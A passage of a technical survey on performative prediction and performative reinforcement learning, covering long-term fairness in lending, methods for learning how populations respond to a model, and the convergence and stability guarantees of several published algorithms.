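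"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tests the rules on a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with separate distributions for Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times as much as a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximization did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered it. The repayment rates come from real data, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point drop for defaulting are assumptions, so the results don't show what happened to actual borrowers.

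The case for fairness rules is stronger if the bank underestimates a group's scores, because it then lends too little and a rule that forces it to lend more is less likely to go too far. Liu and colleagues also suggest maximizing the group's score improvement directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the invented group, a limit slightly above 15 units would let the bank approve the best 50 people. This approach requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers.

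### Repeating the decision

Liu and colleagues analyse a single round. In *ML-fairness-gym*, Srinivasan (2020) describes Google simulations that continue the process for 100 steps, in which borrowers reapply after their scores change. One simulated bank maximizes profit, and another does so subject to equal opportunity.

The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group. More of that group's members defaulted as a result, and the gap between the groups' average scores grew wider than under the profit-maximizing bank. This agrees with the one-step warning about lending too much. But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans over the whole simulation, so someone who judges welfare by access to credit could prefer the equal-opportunity policy despite its effect on credit scores.

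The simulations also showed that equal opportunity at every step does not guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose a bank approves 50% of applicants who would repay their loans in year 1 and 90% of such applicants in year 2, with the same rates for both groups. If one group has a larger share of these applicants in year 1, its approval rate over the two years will be lower.

| | Would repay, year 1 | Would repay, year 2 | Approved over both years |
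|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 | 300 | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Group 2 | 300 | 100 | 240 of 400 (60%) |

Group 2 does worse overall because more of its creditworthy members applied in the strict year. If lending changes who is creditworthy and when they apply, an annual check can miss such a difference indefinitely.

Both simulated banks chose their cutoffs using short-term objectives, and only the evaluation covered many steps. The simulations therefore show the long-run effects of short-sighted rules, not what a far-sighted bank would do.

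### When a far-sighted lender helps borrowers

The invented group can show the difference. Suppose people in the 70% category move to the 90% category if they repay a loan and to the 40% category if they default. People in the 90% category stay there until they default, when they also drop to 40%. The bank never lends to people in the 40% category because those loans lose too much money.

A loan to someone with a 90% chance of repaying earns 0.5 on average, so the bank's discounted profit from such a customer is 0.5/(1 − 0.9γ). A loan to someone with a 70% chance loses 0.5 now, but 70% of the time it creates one of these good customers. Its total value is

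−0.5 + 0.7γ · 0.5/(1 − 0.9γ),

which is positive when γ exceeds 0.625. A bank this patient approves the best 50 people instead of the best 20, and the group's average score rises by 12.75 points in the first round instead of 10.5. The bank changes its borrowers for its own profit, and on average they benefit.

Competition can remove this incentive when rivals would get too much of the benefit from a bank's loans. If 40% of customers leave for another bank after each round, a bank with γ = 0.9 has an effective discount factor of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so it rejects the 70% category.

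A far-sighted lender can also profit from holding borrowers back. Suppose a lender can choose whether to report repayments to the credit bureaus. Reporting raises a borrower's score and attracts cheaper offers from rivals, which reduces the lender's future profit from that borrower from 0.3 to 0.1 a round. A lender with γ = 0 is indifferent, because this round's profit is the same either way, but a lender with any γ above zero does better by not reporting. More generally, a higher γ strengthens the lender's incentive to raise a borrower's score if its future profit rises with the score, and to keep the score down if its future profit falls with it.

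The bank may not be able to tell from its records whether its loans change borrowers. Suppose seven-ninths of borrowers in the 70% category always had a 90% chance of repaying, and the rest never repay. Then 70% repay their first loan, and those who do repay later loans 90% of the time. The first repayment would seem to have improved these borrowers, when it had only shown that they were already reliable. To distinguish the two explanations, the bank could randomly approve some applicants from a group of similar ones and compare their later finances with those of the applicants it rejected.

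Borrowers may also work to improve their own prospects. *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (Xie, Tan and Zhang, 2024) models applicants who improve gradually if they make an effort and who value approval less the longer they have to wait for it. An applicant's qualification is a number x between 0 and 1, and an effort of k divides 1/x² − 1 by (1 + k)² each round. With k = 0.2, someone who starts at 0.6 needs four rounds to reach a cutoff of 0.8 and six to reach 0.9. A higher cutoff requires more improvement but may discourage people from trying, so a lender that wants to encourage improvement has to balance the two effects.

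Approval can increase or reduce people's efforts. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on research presented in 2020 that compared a "leg-up" effect with a "lack of motivation" effect. Fairness constraints helped in the long run only when the leg-up effect was stronger, so the same constraint could reduce inequality in one population and reinforce it in another.

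### Reinforcement learning for long-term fairness

The 2024 survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* defines long-term fairness as achieving and maintaining fairness over time instead of in isolated decisions. Reinforcement learning suits this goal because it can optimize the combined effect of many decisions. But the designer still has to choose a measure of fairness that makes sense over many rounds.

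Xu, Deng and colleagues propose a measure called the long-term benefit rate, which is the total supply of a benefit to a group divided by the group's total demand for it, such as all loans granted divided by all applications received. The bias of a policy is the difference between the groups' rates, and their learning algorithm trades this bias off against the bank's reward. If demand counted only applicants who would repay, the two groups in the table above would have rates of 80% and 60%, so the measure would detect the inequality that annual checks miss. The ordinary Bellman equation doesn't apply directly to the benefit rate, because the rate is a ratio of two totals rather than a sum of costs from each round. Xu and colleagues therefore extend the decision process so that it outputs each group's supply and demand at every step.

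Real data can make such simulations more realistic. For example, *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) uses US mortgage records to simulate how different policies affect inequality. Records of past loans can supply the starting distribution of borrowers, but they don't directly show how the same borrowers would have fared under a different approval policy. The designer usually has to assume how borrowers respond, and a reinforcement learner trained in the simulator will exploit whatever response the designer assumed.

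A long-term fairness measure can also reward the bank for discouraging applicants. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulate people who stop applying after repeated unjust rejections, or after seeing how the bank treats their peers. Suppose 100 members of a group apply each year and the bank approves 40. If 20 of the rejected applicants give up, the next year's approval rate rises from 40% to 50% even if the bank makes no more loans than before. A far-sighted learner penalized for this group's low approval rate could reduce the penalty by driving people away. To remove that incentive, the designer would have to count the people who want a loan but no longer apply, and the bank's records don't include them.

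## Learning to control a population whose response is unknown

A bank that doesn't want to assume how borrowers respond to its forecasts has to learn it from their behavior, and it can't do this by simply retraining. In the two-group bank, a forecast of p moves the weaker group's default rate from q to 0.15 + 0.75q + 0.05p. A bank that retrains always forecasts last year's rate, so p = q, and its records show only that the next rate is 0.15 + 0.8q. The bank can't determine from these records how much of the 0.8 comes from last year's rate and how much from its forecast.

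| Weight of last year's rate | Weight of the forecast | Best forecast to keep forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 100% |

Under retraining, these three populations produce identical records and settle at the same default rate of 75%. Random shocks don't help tell them apart, because the next forecast moves with each shock. The bank can learn which population it has only by publishing forecasts that differ from those retraining would produce. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this, from searching for the best fixed model to the more ambitious search for the best sequence of models.

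### Extrapolating from recent deployments

Izzo and colleagues look for the model with the lowest long-run loss, using a method they call stateful performative gradient descent. After each deployment, the institution draws a sample and estimates a few numbers that describe the population, such as the average of each feature. The institution must already know the type of distribution, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean, so that these numbers determine the whole distribution.

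The method then compares the latest deployment with earlier ones. Each comparison gives the change in the model, the change in the population before deployment, and the change in the population after it. A regression of the third change on the first two estimates two matrices, B for the effect of the model on the next population and M for the effect of the old population. Suppose the bank has these three years of records.

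| Year | Default rate before | Forecast | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| 2 | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| 3 | 72% | 72% | 72.6% |

In year 1, the forecast and the previous year's rate were both 2 points lower than in year 3, and the rate that followed was 1.6 points lower, so B + M = 0.8. In year 2, the forecast was 3 points higher than in year 3, the previous year's rate was 1 point lower, and the rate that followed was 0.6 points lower, so 3B − M = −0.6. These equations give B = 0.05 and M = 0.75. B and M can be separated because the bank's forecast in year 2 differed from the previous year's rate.

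The institution can now extrapolate. If it changes its model and keeps the change, the population moves by B in the first round, by a further MB in the second, by M²B in the third, and so on. The total is

(I + M + M² + …)B = (I − M)⁻¹B,

which for the bank is the long-run effect of 0.2 calculated earlier. After three years, the bank can calculate an effect that would take more than a decade to appear almost in full.

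The institution uses this estimate to calculate the slope of the long-run loss, including both fit and influence, and moves the model a small step downhill. It uses the current population in place of the settled one, which is a fair approximation if the steps are small enough for the population to keep up. It also adds random noise to each step so that recent models differ in every direction and the regression has a solution. Izzo and colleagues report that this noise is often unnecessary in practice.

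The smallest squared slope among T deployments is provably at most of the order of T^(−1/5) + e^(1/5), where e is the error in measuring the population. This guarantee is weak, because halving the first term takes 32 times as many deployments, and halving the second requires a measurement error 32 times smaller, which takes about a thousand times as many people in each sample.

Measurement error is a serious problem when the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome. Raising the bank's forecast by 3 points raises the default rate by only 0.15 points in the first year. To measure a default rate near 75% with a standard error of 0.05 points, a third of that effect, the bank needs about 750,000 borrowers in the group. If it raised the forecast by 20 points instead, it would need only about 17,000 for the same relative precision.

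The method did much better in simulations than it is guaranteed to do. In one, it came close to the optimum within 50 deployments, even though the population needed 64 rounds to lose 99% of its old state. In another, spammers gradually rewrote their messages to get past a filter. The method found the best filter in six deployments, while retraining by gradient steps ended with a loss about 10% higher. The spammers' average response was exactly linear, which makes extrapolation easy, but the method also reached the optimum in a test with a nonlinear response.

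A large model has too many parameters for the institution to try changes in every direction. Izzo and colleagues point out that people usually respond to something simpler than the parameters, such as their credit score. The institution can therefore estimate how people respond to the score and calculate how each parameter affects the score.

### Waiting for the population to settle

A simpler approach is to keep each model in place until the population has nearly finished responding, then observe the result and update. Ray, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, analyse this approach for populations in which the old state's influence decays geometrically. They call each period with a fixed decision an epoch. In the two-group bank, about 1% of the old population's influence remains after 16 years.

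One version of their method needs no model of the response. The institution shifts its model by a small distance r in a random direction and observes the loss at the end of the epoch. For a model with a single parameter, the estimated slope is +loss/r after an upward shift and −loss/r after a downward one. Suppose the bank shifts a forecast of 75% by 5 points. The long-run loss is 0.184 at 80% and 0.194 at 70%, so the estimated slope is either 3.68 or −3.88. Their average, −0.1, is the correct slope, but any single estimate is nearly useless. To get a standard error half the size of the true slope, the bank would have to average about 5,700 epochs. This might be feasible for a website that can change its model every minute, but not for a bank that updates annually.

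A second version assumes that people's data shift by a fixed multiple of the decision, and that the institution knows this multiple and the speed of decay. The institution can then calculate the slope from a sample. This version needs on the order of 1/ε rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the expected squared distance from the best fixed model below ε. The version without a model needs on the order of d²/ε² rounds, where d is the number of parameters. Both guarantees require the long-run loss to be strongly convex. In the two-group bank example, this holds only if the forecasts' long-run effect on default rates is below one half.

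Ray and colleagues tested their algorithms in simulations using data from SFpark, a trial of demand-based street parking prices. The resulting prices brought occupancy closer to the city's target and were lower overall.

Waiting for the population to settle wastes the data that arrive in the meantime. *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* (Liu, Li and Wai, 2024) uses every observation in an epoch and updates the model during the epoch, giving more weight to observations near the end, when the population has adjusted further. The method doesn't require a convex loss or a particular form of response, but it needs on the order of d²/ε³ samples to bring the expected squared slope below ε.

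### Adding anticipation to retraining

Real responses need not be linear. In *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization*, He, Bolognani and colleagues (2025) model each person's state as a nonlinear function of their previous state, the institution's decision and fixed personal characteristics. In every round, the institution samples some people and updates its decision using two terms. The adaptation term lowers the loss on those people as they are now, like ordinary retraining. The anticipation term is the long-run sensitivity of each person's state to the decision, multiplied by the effect of that state on the loss.

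The institution therefore needs only this sensitivity, not the whole transition rule. For a linear response, the sensitivity is the same (I − M)⁻¹B as before. The average squared slope then falls in proportion to 1/√T, as it does for standard stochastic gradient descent on data that don't react. The main guarantee requires that a fixed decision always lead each person to one settled state, and that differences in starting states shrink every round.

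The rate is faster partly because the guarantee takes the sensitivity, the hardest part of the problem, as given. He and colleagues leave the effect of errors in the sensitivity to future work, though they note that institutions can often learn it from data.

The main simulation has a political party choose its position on 20 issues to appeal to 1,000 voters. Voters who lean towards the party's position move closer to it, and those who lean away move further off. A party that anticipated these shifts came closer to the best achievable support than one using either of two retraining methods, which left more voters opposed to it. When voters' original opinions mattered less, the advantage shrank, and a party that retrained only every fifth round split the electorate into two camps. The anticipating party calculated voters' sensitivity from the simulation's true equations, so the experiment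 shows the value of knowing the response but doesn't test whether a party could learn it.

### Choosing a population and steering towards it

Kumar and colleagues also assume that the institution knows how the population responds, and their guarantee against the best fixed model weakens as the population's memory lengthens. They measure this effect with the effective memory capacity, which for geometric decay is at most on the order of 1/δ², where δ is the weight of the new response. Lowering δ from 0.25 to 0.1 raises 1/δ² from 16 to 100.

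The algorithm in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) first chooses the next target population, a small step from the present one, and then looks for a model that produces it. It works in this order because the loss may be a complicated function of the model but a simple, convex function of the population.

This works if the population is locally controllable, meaning that from any state the institution can keep the population where it is or move it a short way in any direction. In the two-group bank, holding the default rate at q requires a forecast of 5q − 3. Since forecasts lie between 0% and 100%, the bank can hold any rate from 60% to 80%. As the rate approaches 80%, the bank can raise it less each year, by at most a quarter of the remaining distance. Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden allow for this by keeping their targets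 slightly away from the edge.

If the institution knows the response, its total regret over T rounds against the best fixed state grows only as √T. In performative prediction, the same rate holds against the best fixed model, provided that each target state has a model that holds the population there. Some such condition is necessary, because if the institution can't hold the population near the best state, there are losses for which every algorithm has regret proportional to T. Outside shocks also add regret in proportion to their total size, and no algorithm can avoid this.

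When the response is unknown, the algorithm makes small moves in several nearly perpendicular directions around each target and uses the results to update a local linear estimate of the response. Each update requires a number of moves proportional to the number of model parameters. Regret still grows only as √T if the response is nearly linear over short distances, doesn't change over time and satisfies some smoothness conditions. The institution also has to start with an action that keeps the population roughly still. An established bank may already have one. If it has forecast 50% for years and the default rate has settled at 70%, it can start by continuing to forecast 50%.

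### Planning from a summary of the population

Chen and Hanasusanto look for the best plan instead of the best fixed model or state. Planning over whole distributions would take too much data and computation, so they describe the population by a short list of averages, x. For traffic, the list might contain the flow and speed on each main road. For every action, x must determine the expected reward and the next list. An overall default rate is not enough if some groups of borrowers respond later than others.

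In each round, the institution estimates x from one sample, chooses an action, and measures the reward on a second sample. If it used the same sample for both, it might choose an action that fits the noise in that sample and then overestimate its reward. Rewards and transitions follow equations with known features and unknown coefficients. The institution estimates the coefficients by regression on past rounds, which also gives a range of values consistent with the data.

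The planner optimistically chooses the plan with the highest total reward under any coefficients in that range. If an action works as well as predicted, the planner loses no reward by choosing it. Otherwise, the result rules out the coefficients that made the action look attractive. The planner therefore directs its experiments towards actions that might be worth using.

However, the planner may also be too hopeful about where an action will take the population. A small error in the predicted state could then cause a large error in the value of the plan. Chen and Hanasusanto rule this out with a condition they call recoverability. Take any two states x and y, and any action at x. There must be an action at y for which

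- the rewards differ by at most L times the distance between x and y, and
- the next states are at most α times as far apart as x and y, where α is below 1.

Applying the condition repeatedly limits the difference between the best total rewards from x and y. The first round contributes at most L times the distance between x and y, the second at most αL times, the third at most α²L times, and so on. The total is at most L/(1 − α) times the distance, however long the horizon. In the two-group bank, publishing the same forecast from both states gives α = 0.75, and L is 1 under the Brier score. If the bank is one percentage point wrong about the default rate, the total value of its plan is therefore wrong by at most 0.04.

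It is enough for the true population to be recoverable, even if the data also fit coefficients that would make it unrecoverable. The planner considers every combination of action, reward and next state that fits the data, and keeps only those with a suitable match from every other state. With this pruning, average regret against the best plan tends to zero if the number of samples per round grows slightly faster than the square of the logarithm of the horizon and the planner's numerical grid becomes finer.

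Chen and Hanasusanto compared three planners on an artificial one-dimensional system, with 105 runs at each of several horizons from 400 to 12,800 rounds. A planner that treated its current estimates as correct kept choosing actions close to zero, so it learned little about what other actions would do. An optimistic planner without pruning explored more, but lost reward by aiming for states that the real system couldn't reach. The planner with pruning had the lowest regret.

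In the supermarket simulation, deliberate exploration mattered less than planning. Planning with current estimates raised profit by 10.8%, and adding optimism, without pruning, raised it by only a further 1.7%. Learning was also fairly easy because shoppers' memory consisted of a single reference price, which the seller could observe exactly.

### Populations that can't recover

An invented example shows where Chen and Hanasusanto's lower bound of (T − 1)/2 for irreversible populations comes from. Suppose drivers in a new town form permanent habits on the first day, depending on whether the first forecast is high or low. In type A towns, a high forecast leads to perfectly predictable traffic and a loss of 0 a day from then on, while a low forecast leads to a loss of 1 a day. In type B towns, these losses are reversed. The first day's loss is the same whatever the forecast.

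The service learns the type from its first forecast, but too late to use the information. If both types are equally likely, any forecast has an even chance of being wrong, so the expected loss over the remaining T − 1 days is (T − 1)/2. A planner who knew the type would lose nothing. Larger samples wouldn't reduce this loss, because noise doesn't cause it. Small experiments wouldn't either, since even a small one is irreversible.

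In the two-group bank, by contrast, the effects of a mistake fade. A forecast that is 20 points too high for one year raises the next default rate by 1 point, and less than a quarter of that increase remains after five more years. The bank can therefore experiment with little lasting effect. But it can't confirm beforehand that its population responds this way, because it would need the same sort of experiment to find out. Chen and Hanasusanto's planner takes L and α as inputs.

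### Exploration as an intervention

All of these methods learn by changing models that already affect people. A bank can't test an interest rate without charging it to someone. Suppose it raises its forecast by 3 points for 750,000 borrowers, the number it needs to measure the effect. About 1,125 more of them default in the first year, and even if the bank then reverses the change, the population's memory brings the total to about 4,500. With a 20-point increase for 17,000 borrowers, about 170 more default in the first year and about 680 in total, so the larger increase does less harm overall but much more harm per borrower.

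Lowering the forecast by the same amount would be just as informative and would prevent defaults instead of causing them. A bank that cared about its borrowers could therefore choose to experiment in that direction. Methods that add random noise or shift the model at random don't choose a direction, and optimistic planning chooses the one that may benefit the institution most.

Recoverability doesn't protect borrowers, because it concerns only the summary of the population and the institution's rewards. The default rate can return to its old level while the people who defaulted during the experiment still have damaged credit records. To account for this harm, the institution would have to include it in its rewards and record it in the state.

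An experiment may also lose more accuracy than it ever gains. If the bank moves its forecast 20 points from the stable forecast of 75% for one year, up or down with equal chance, its expected loss that year rises by 0.036. Switching from the stable forecast to the best fixed one would reduce its loss by 0.0042 a year in the long run, so the bank would need almost nine years to make up for one year of experimenting.

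Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the long-run loss can mean inducing people to behave in ways that make them easy to classify, which may not benefit them most. They add that it can also produce a population that is better for both sides.

### Data needs compared with retraining

Retraining needs no experiments, and its guarantees improve quickly with more data. The table shows how many times more rounds or samples each guarantee needs to cut its error to a tenth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

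| Method | Where it ends up | Increase for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining by small steps (Li and Wai) | Stable model | 10 |
| Ray and colleagues, form of the response known | Best fixed model | 10 |
| Ray and colleagues, only losses observed | Best fixed model | 100 |
| He and colleagues, sensitivity known | Point where the long-run loss is flat | 100 |
| Liu, Li and Wai | Point where the long-run loss is flat | 1,000 |
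| Izzo and colleagues | Point where the long-run loss is flat | 100,000 |

The first three rows measure the squared distance from the final model and the others measure the squared slope of the loss, so they are only roughly comparable. The figures are also upper limits, and Izzo and colleagues' method needed only six deployments in the spam simulation. Still, it is plausible that an institution that knows how people respond can find the best fixed model about as fast as retraining finds a stable one, and that most of the additional data is used to learn the response.

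When the institution observes only losses, the required data also grow with d², where d is the number of parameters, so a model with 11 parameters needs on the order of 121 times as much data as a model with one. This favors institutions that can redeploy often and observe millions of people, such as large online platforms. A lender that updates its model once a year would need to know the form of the response beforehand, or settle for the stable model.

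## When the decision process itself reacts to the policy

Suppose a music service has learned from past listeners how a person's mood changes after each song, and it chooses songs to maximize enjoyment over many months. Once it deploys a new policy, listeners get used to the new selection and their reactions change. What the service learned about mood changes is then no longer accurate, and using it to plan further ahead doesn't correct it.

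Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) formalized this problem in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Deploying a policy π induces a decision process M(π) whose transition rule and rewards depend on π, while the states, actions and discount factor stay the same. Let V(π, M) be the expected discounted reward of π in a process M. The performative value of π is V(π, M(π)), its value in the process it induces. An optimal policy has the highest performative value. A stable policy π_S is the best policy for M(π_S), so a learner that replans after deploying it has no reason to change it.

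Their smallest example has one state and two actions. One can read the actions as playing a familiar song, with probability θ, or a new one. The reward is 0.5 − εθ for a familiar song and 0.5 + εθ for a new one, because listeners tire of familiar songs that are played often and welcome new ones more when they are rare. The average reward is 0.5 + εθ − 2εθ², which is highest at θ = 1/4. With ε = 0.2, the two policies compare as follows.

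| Policy | Familiar songs | Reward for a familiar song | Reward for a new song | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Optimal | 25% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

A planner that takes the optimal policy's rewards as fixed will switch entirely to new songs and expect an average reward of 0.55. After listeners respond, it gets 0.50. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the discounted total is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so the optimal policy is 5% better than this planner's policy for every γ.

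### Two layers of influence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy influences which states it encounters. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) describes performativity as an additional layer, in which the policy also changes the process that generates the data. If we treat the population as the state, people's reactions are ordinary state transitions. The transition map stays fixed, and the planner can calculate where each action leads. In performative reinforcement learning, people's reactions change the process itself, and a planner that solves for the best policy under the current process does not account for this change.

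An agent's model of the world can also depend on its policy even if the environment doesn't react. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) considers an agent that refits its model to data gathered by its latest policy. The dependence disappears in the long run if the model can represent the environment's true rules and every policy visits all the states, since the policy then affects only how often the agent sees each transition.

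### When the reaction fits into the state

Sometimes the planner can move the reaction into the first layer. Suppose listeners respond to a running average z of how often they have heard familiar songs, and z moves a quarter of the way towards the service's current θ each day. If the service records z and treats it as the state, the rules are fixed again and Bellman's equation applies. The share of familiar songs the service settles on now depends on its horizon. If each day's rewards depend on the updated z, that share is 10% with γ = 0, 21.7% with γ = 0.9, and close to the optimal 25% with γ near 1.

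This conversion requires a quantity that the planner can observe, that follows a fixed rule, and that determines the current rewards and transitions. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) explains how it can fail in lending. In the paper's model, a group's rate of applying for loans depends on past approvals, but the lender doesn't observe that rate directly. If a group stops applying, the lender gets no more data about it. Two policies that treat all remaining applicants alike could then affect the missing group differently, but the lender's records would be the same under both. The state could distinguish the two policies only if it included the policy itself.

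The first obstacle is a measurement problem, which a lender could reduce by surveying people who don't apply. The second is more serious when people respond to how a policy would treat them, for example by deciding not to apply after reading the published criteria.

If the new environment depends only on the deployed policy and the previous environment, the planner can instead treat the current environment as the state and the whole policy as a single action, just as the predictor was the action in the population model. This is valid in principle but hard in practice, because a decision process with 100 states and two actions per state has about 10³⁰ deterministic policies, and the planner may learn a policy's effect only by deploying it.

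### Repeated optimization over occupancy measures

Mandal and colleagues study a simpler learner. After each deployment, it observes the new rules, finds the policy that would be best if those rules stayed fixed, and deploys that policy next.

They represent a policy by its occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The total reward is the sum of x(s, a)r(s, a). For each state, the discounted visits must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the expected discounted arrivals from all states. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the probability of choosing a there. The best occupancy measures for given rules form a convex set, whereas the best policies may not, which lets them prove that a stable solution exists if the rules don't change too abruptly.

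Retraining may still fail to find it, so in round t the learner maximizes a regularized objective,

Σ x(s, a)rₜ(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ x(s, a)².

The penalty discourages the learner from concentrating on a few actions and makes its choice change gradually with the rewards. For the music service with γ = 0.9, the next probability of a familiar song is 0.5 − (0.02/λ)θ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.01, a service that starts at 0% alternates between 0% and 50% forever. With λ = 0.04, the probability settles at 33%, where the average reward is 0.522. A very large λ brings the probability close to 50%, where the average reward is again 0.5.

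For S states, Mandal and colleagues prove convergence if λ exceeds

12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴,

where ε_r and ε_p limit how much the rewards and transitions change when the occupancy measure changes. If λ is twice this bound, the distance from the stable solution falls below δ within 4 ln(2/(δ(1 − γ))) rounds. That is 31 rounds for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

The bound can be far larger than necessary. For the music service, it requires λ above 4,800, although retraining converges for any λ above 0.02. The bound also grows quickly with the horizon. At the same sensitivity, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it 10,000 times as large.

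Retraining converges to a policy that is stable for the regularized objective and approximately stable for the original rewards, with an error of at most the order of S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶. A further bound shows that the learned policy approaches the optimal one as the environment's sensitivity to it goes to zero.

Mandal and colleagues tested the method on a grid where one agent proposes moves and others can overrule them but incur a penalty for doing so. When the others responded very sharply to changes in the first agent's policy, retraining never converged. When they responded more smoothly, it converged only if λ was large enough.

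A learner with limited data sees only the states its current policy visits, so the guarantees require that policy to visit every state and take every action that the next best policy would. When some of the data is corrupted, the method of Pollatos and colleagues still converges to an approximately stable policy, with an error proportional to the square root of the corrupted share.

### Gradual change and large state spaces

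Users of a platform often adapt to a new policy over several rounds. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) model this in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, where each round's environment depends on the previous environment and the deployed policy. If the influence of past environments fades, keeping one policy in place leads to a limiting environment. A stable policy is the best policy for the limiting environment it produces.

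Retraining every round still converges with enough regularization. Delaying each retraining until the environment has nearly settled requires less regularization when the policy's influence is weak. A new third method also uses the data collected while waiting, but takes more samples from later rounds. Suppose the learner retrains every 20 rounds and takes 20% more samples in each round than in the one before. It then never takes more than about 17% of the samples in a single round that a learner using only the last round would need. This saving depends on the environment changing slowly enough that older samples remain informative. In grid simulations, the new method converged faster than the other two.

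All these bounds grow with the number of states, which can be very large. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, assume that rewards and transitions are linear in D known features of each state and action. The required regularization and the speed of convergence then depend on D instead of directly on the number of states. As before, each further digit of precision takes a fixed number of extra rounds. But the features must be rich enough to distinguish different occupancy measures, and the transition rule's sensitivity must stay below a fixed limit, however strong the regularization.

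### Reaching an optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) replaces retraining with a method that measures the effect of deployment. The learner deploys two policies that differ slightly from the current one in opposite directions, lets the environment respond to each, and compares their values. It averages many of these comparisons, made in random directions, then takes a small step towards the actions that appear best.

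In the music service example, a familiar song earns 0.48 and a new one 0.52 at θ = 0.1, so retraining lowers θ to zero. If the service instead tries θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.15, it finds average rewards of 0.509 and 0.521 and raises θ. The slope of the average reward at θ = 0.1 is 0.12. Playing familiar songs more often at fixed rewards contributes −0.04, which is the only part retraining uses, and the change in the rewards contributes +0.16.

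Following the slope could lead to a local peak. Chen and Huang prove that any point where the slope is zero is optimal if their regularizer, which rewards randomness in the policy, is strong enough relative to the environment's reaction. They also assume that the rules change smoothly with the policy and that every policy visits all states often enough. The method then comes within ε of the best regularized value after about 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach and extends the standard formula for a policy's gradient to include the policy's effect on the rules.

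### Local and global stability

An environment may react so abruptly to a policy that no single stable policy exists. In performative prediction, randomizing among models solves this problem however the population responds. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that randomizing among policies does not always solve it when the policies affect transition probabilities.

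A mixture is globally stable if no single alternative policy would have done better, on average, under the rules that the mixture's policies brought about. It is locally stable if no alternative policy would have done better when its actions are weighted by how often the deployed policies visit each state. This weighting doesn't account for the different states that the alternative would visit.

A courier who must pass two checkpoints, choosing left or right at each, illustrates the difference. The environment blocks the same side at both checkpoints, whichever one the courier's policy favours, and leaves the other open. Suppose the courier mixes equally between a policy that slightly favours left and one that slightly favours right. About 25% of deliveries get through. Changing the choice at one checkpoint gains nothing, because each side is open half the time. But going left at both checkpoints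 would succeed whenever left was open, which is 50% of the time. The mixture is almost perfectly locally stable but far from globally stable. Mandal's proof implies that every mixture in this example leaves a gap of at least 25 percentage points.

Yet the courier could not get this gain, because if it always went left, the environment would block left and no deliveries would get through. Both kinds of stability depend on how the alternative performs under rules that other policies produced. Once the environment responds, no policy can do better than the courier's 25%.

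Mandal proves that a simple algorithm reaches local stability without any assumption about how the environment reacts. In each state it raises the probability of actions with high values, adjusting more in states that the current policy visits often. With A actions, the remaining gap after T rounds is at most

√(S ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)².

For global stability, Mandal assumes that all transition rules stay within a distance ε_P of one reference rule, though they may jump abruptly within that range. A version of the algorithm without the visit weights then has a gap of at most

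√(ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)² + γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

The second term doesn't shrink with more rounds. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01 it equals 9, while the highest possible total reward is 10, so the guarantee is nearly vacuous. It becomes informative only if ε_P is well below (1 − γ)², so planners with γ close to 1 need an environment whose transitions hardly react to the policy.

Some floor is unavoidable, since in a version of the courier example every mixture leaves a gap of order γ²ε_P²/(1 − γ), however much data the learner has. Mandal also proves a larger floor of γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), but only for learners that have seen at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories in a problem with K actions. For 24 actions and ε_P = 0.1, that limit is 100 trajectories.

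| Method | Result | Main condition | Work for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized retraining | Stable policy for the regularized objective | Rules change little with the policy | A fixed number of extra rounds |
| Comparing deployed policies | Optimal policy for the regularized objective | Smooth response and strong regularization | About 10,000 times as many evaluations |
| Visit-weighted updates | Locally stable mixture | None | 100 times as many rounds |
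| Unweighted updates | Globally stable mixture, up to a floor | Transitions stay near a reference rule | 100 times as many rounds, until the floor |

Several learners can also change the decision process for one another. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a stable equilibrium exists in games where a single function tracks every player's gains, provided the environment isn't too sensitive to the players' policies. Mandal extends the assumption-free local result to arbitrary games.

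### Foresight within fixed rules

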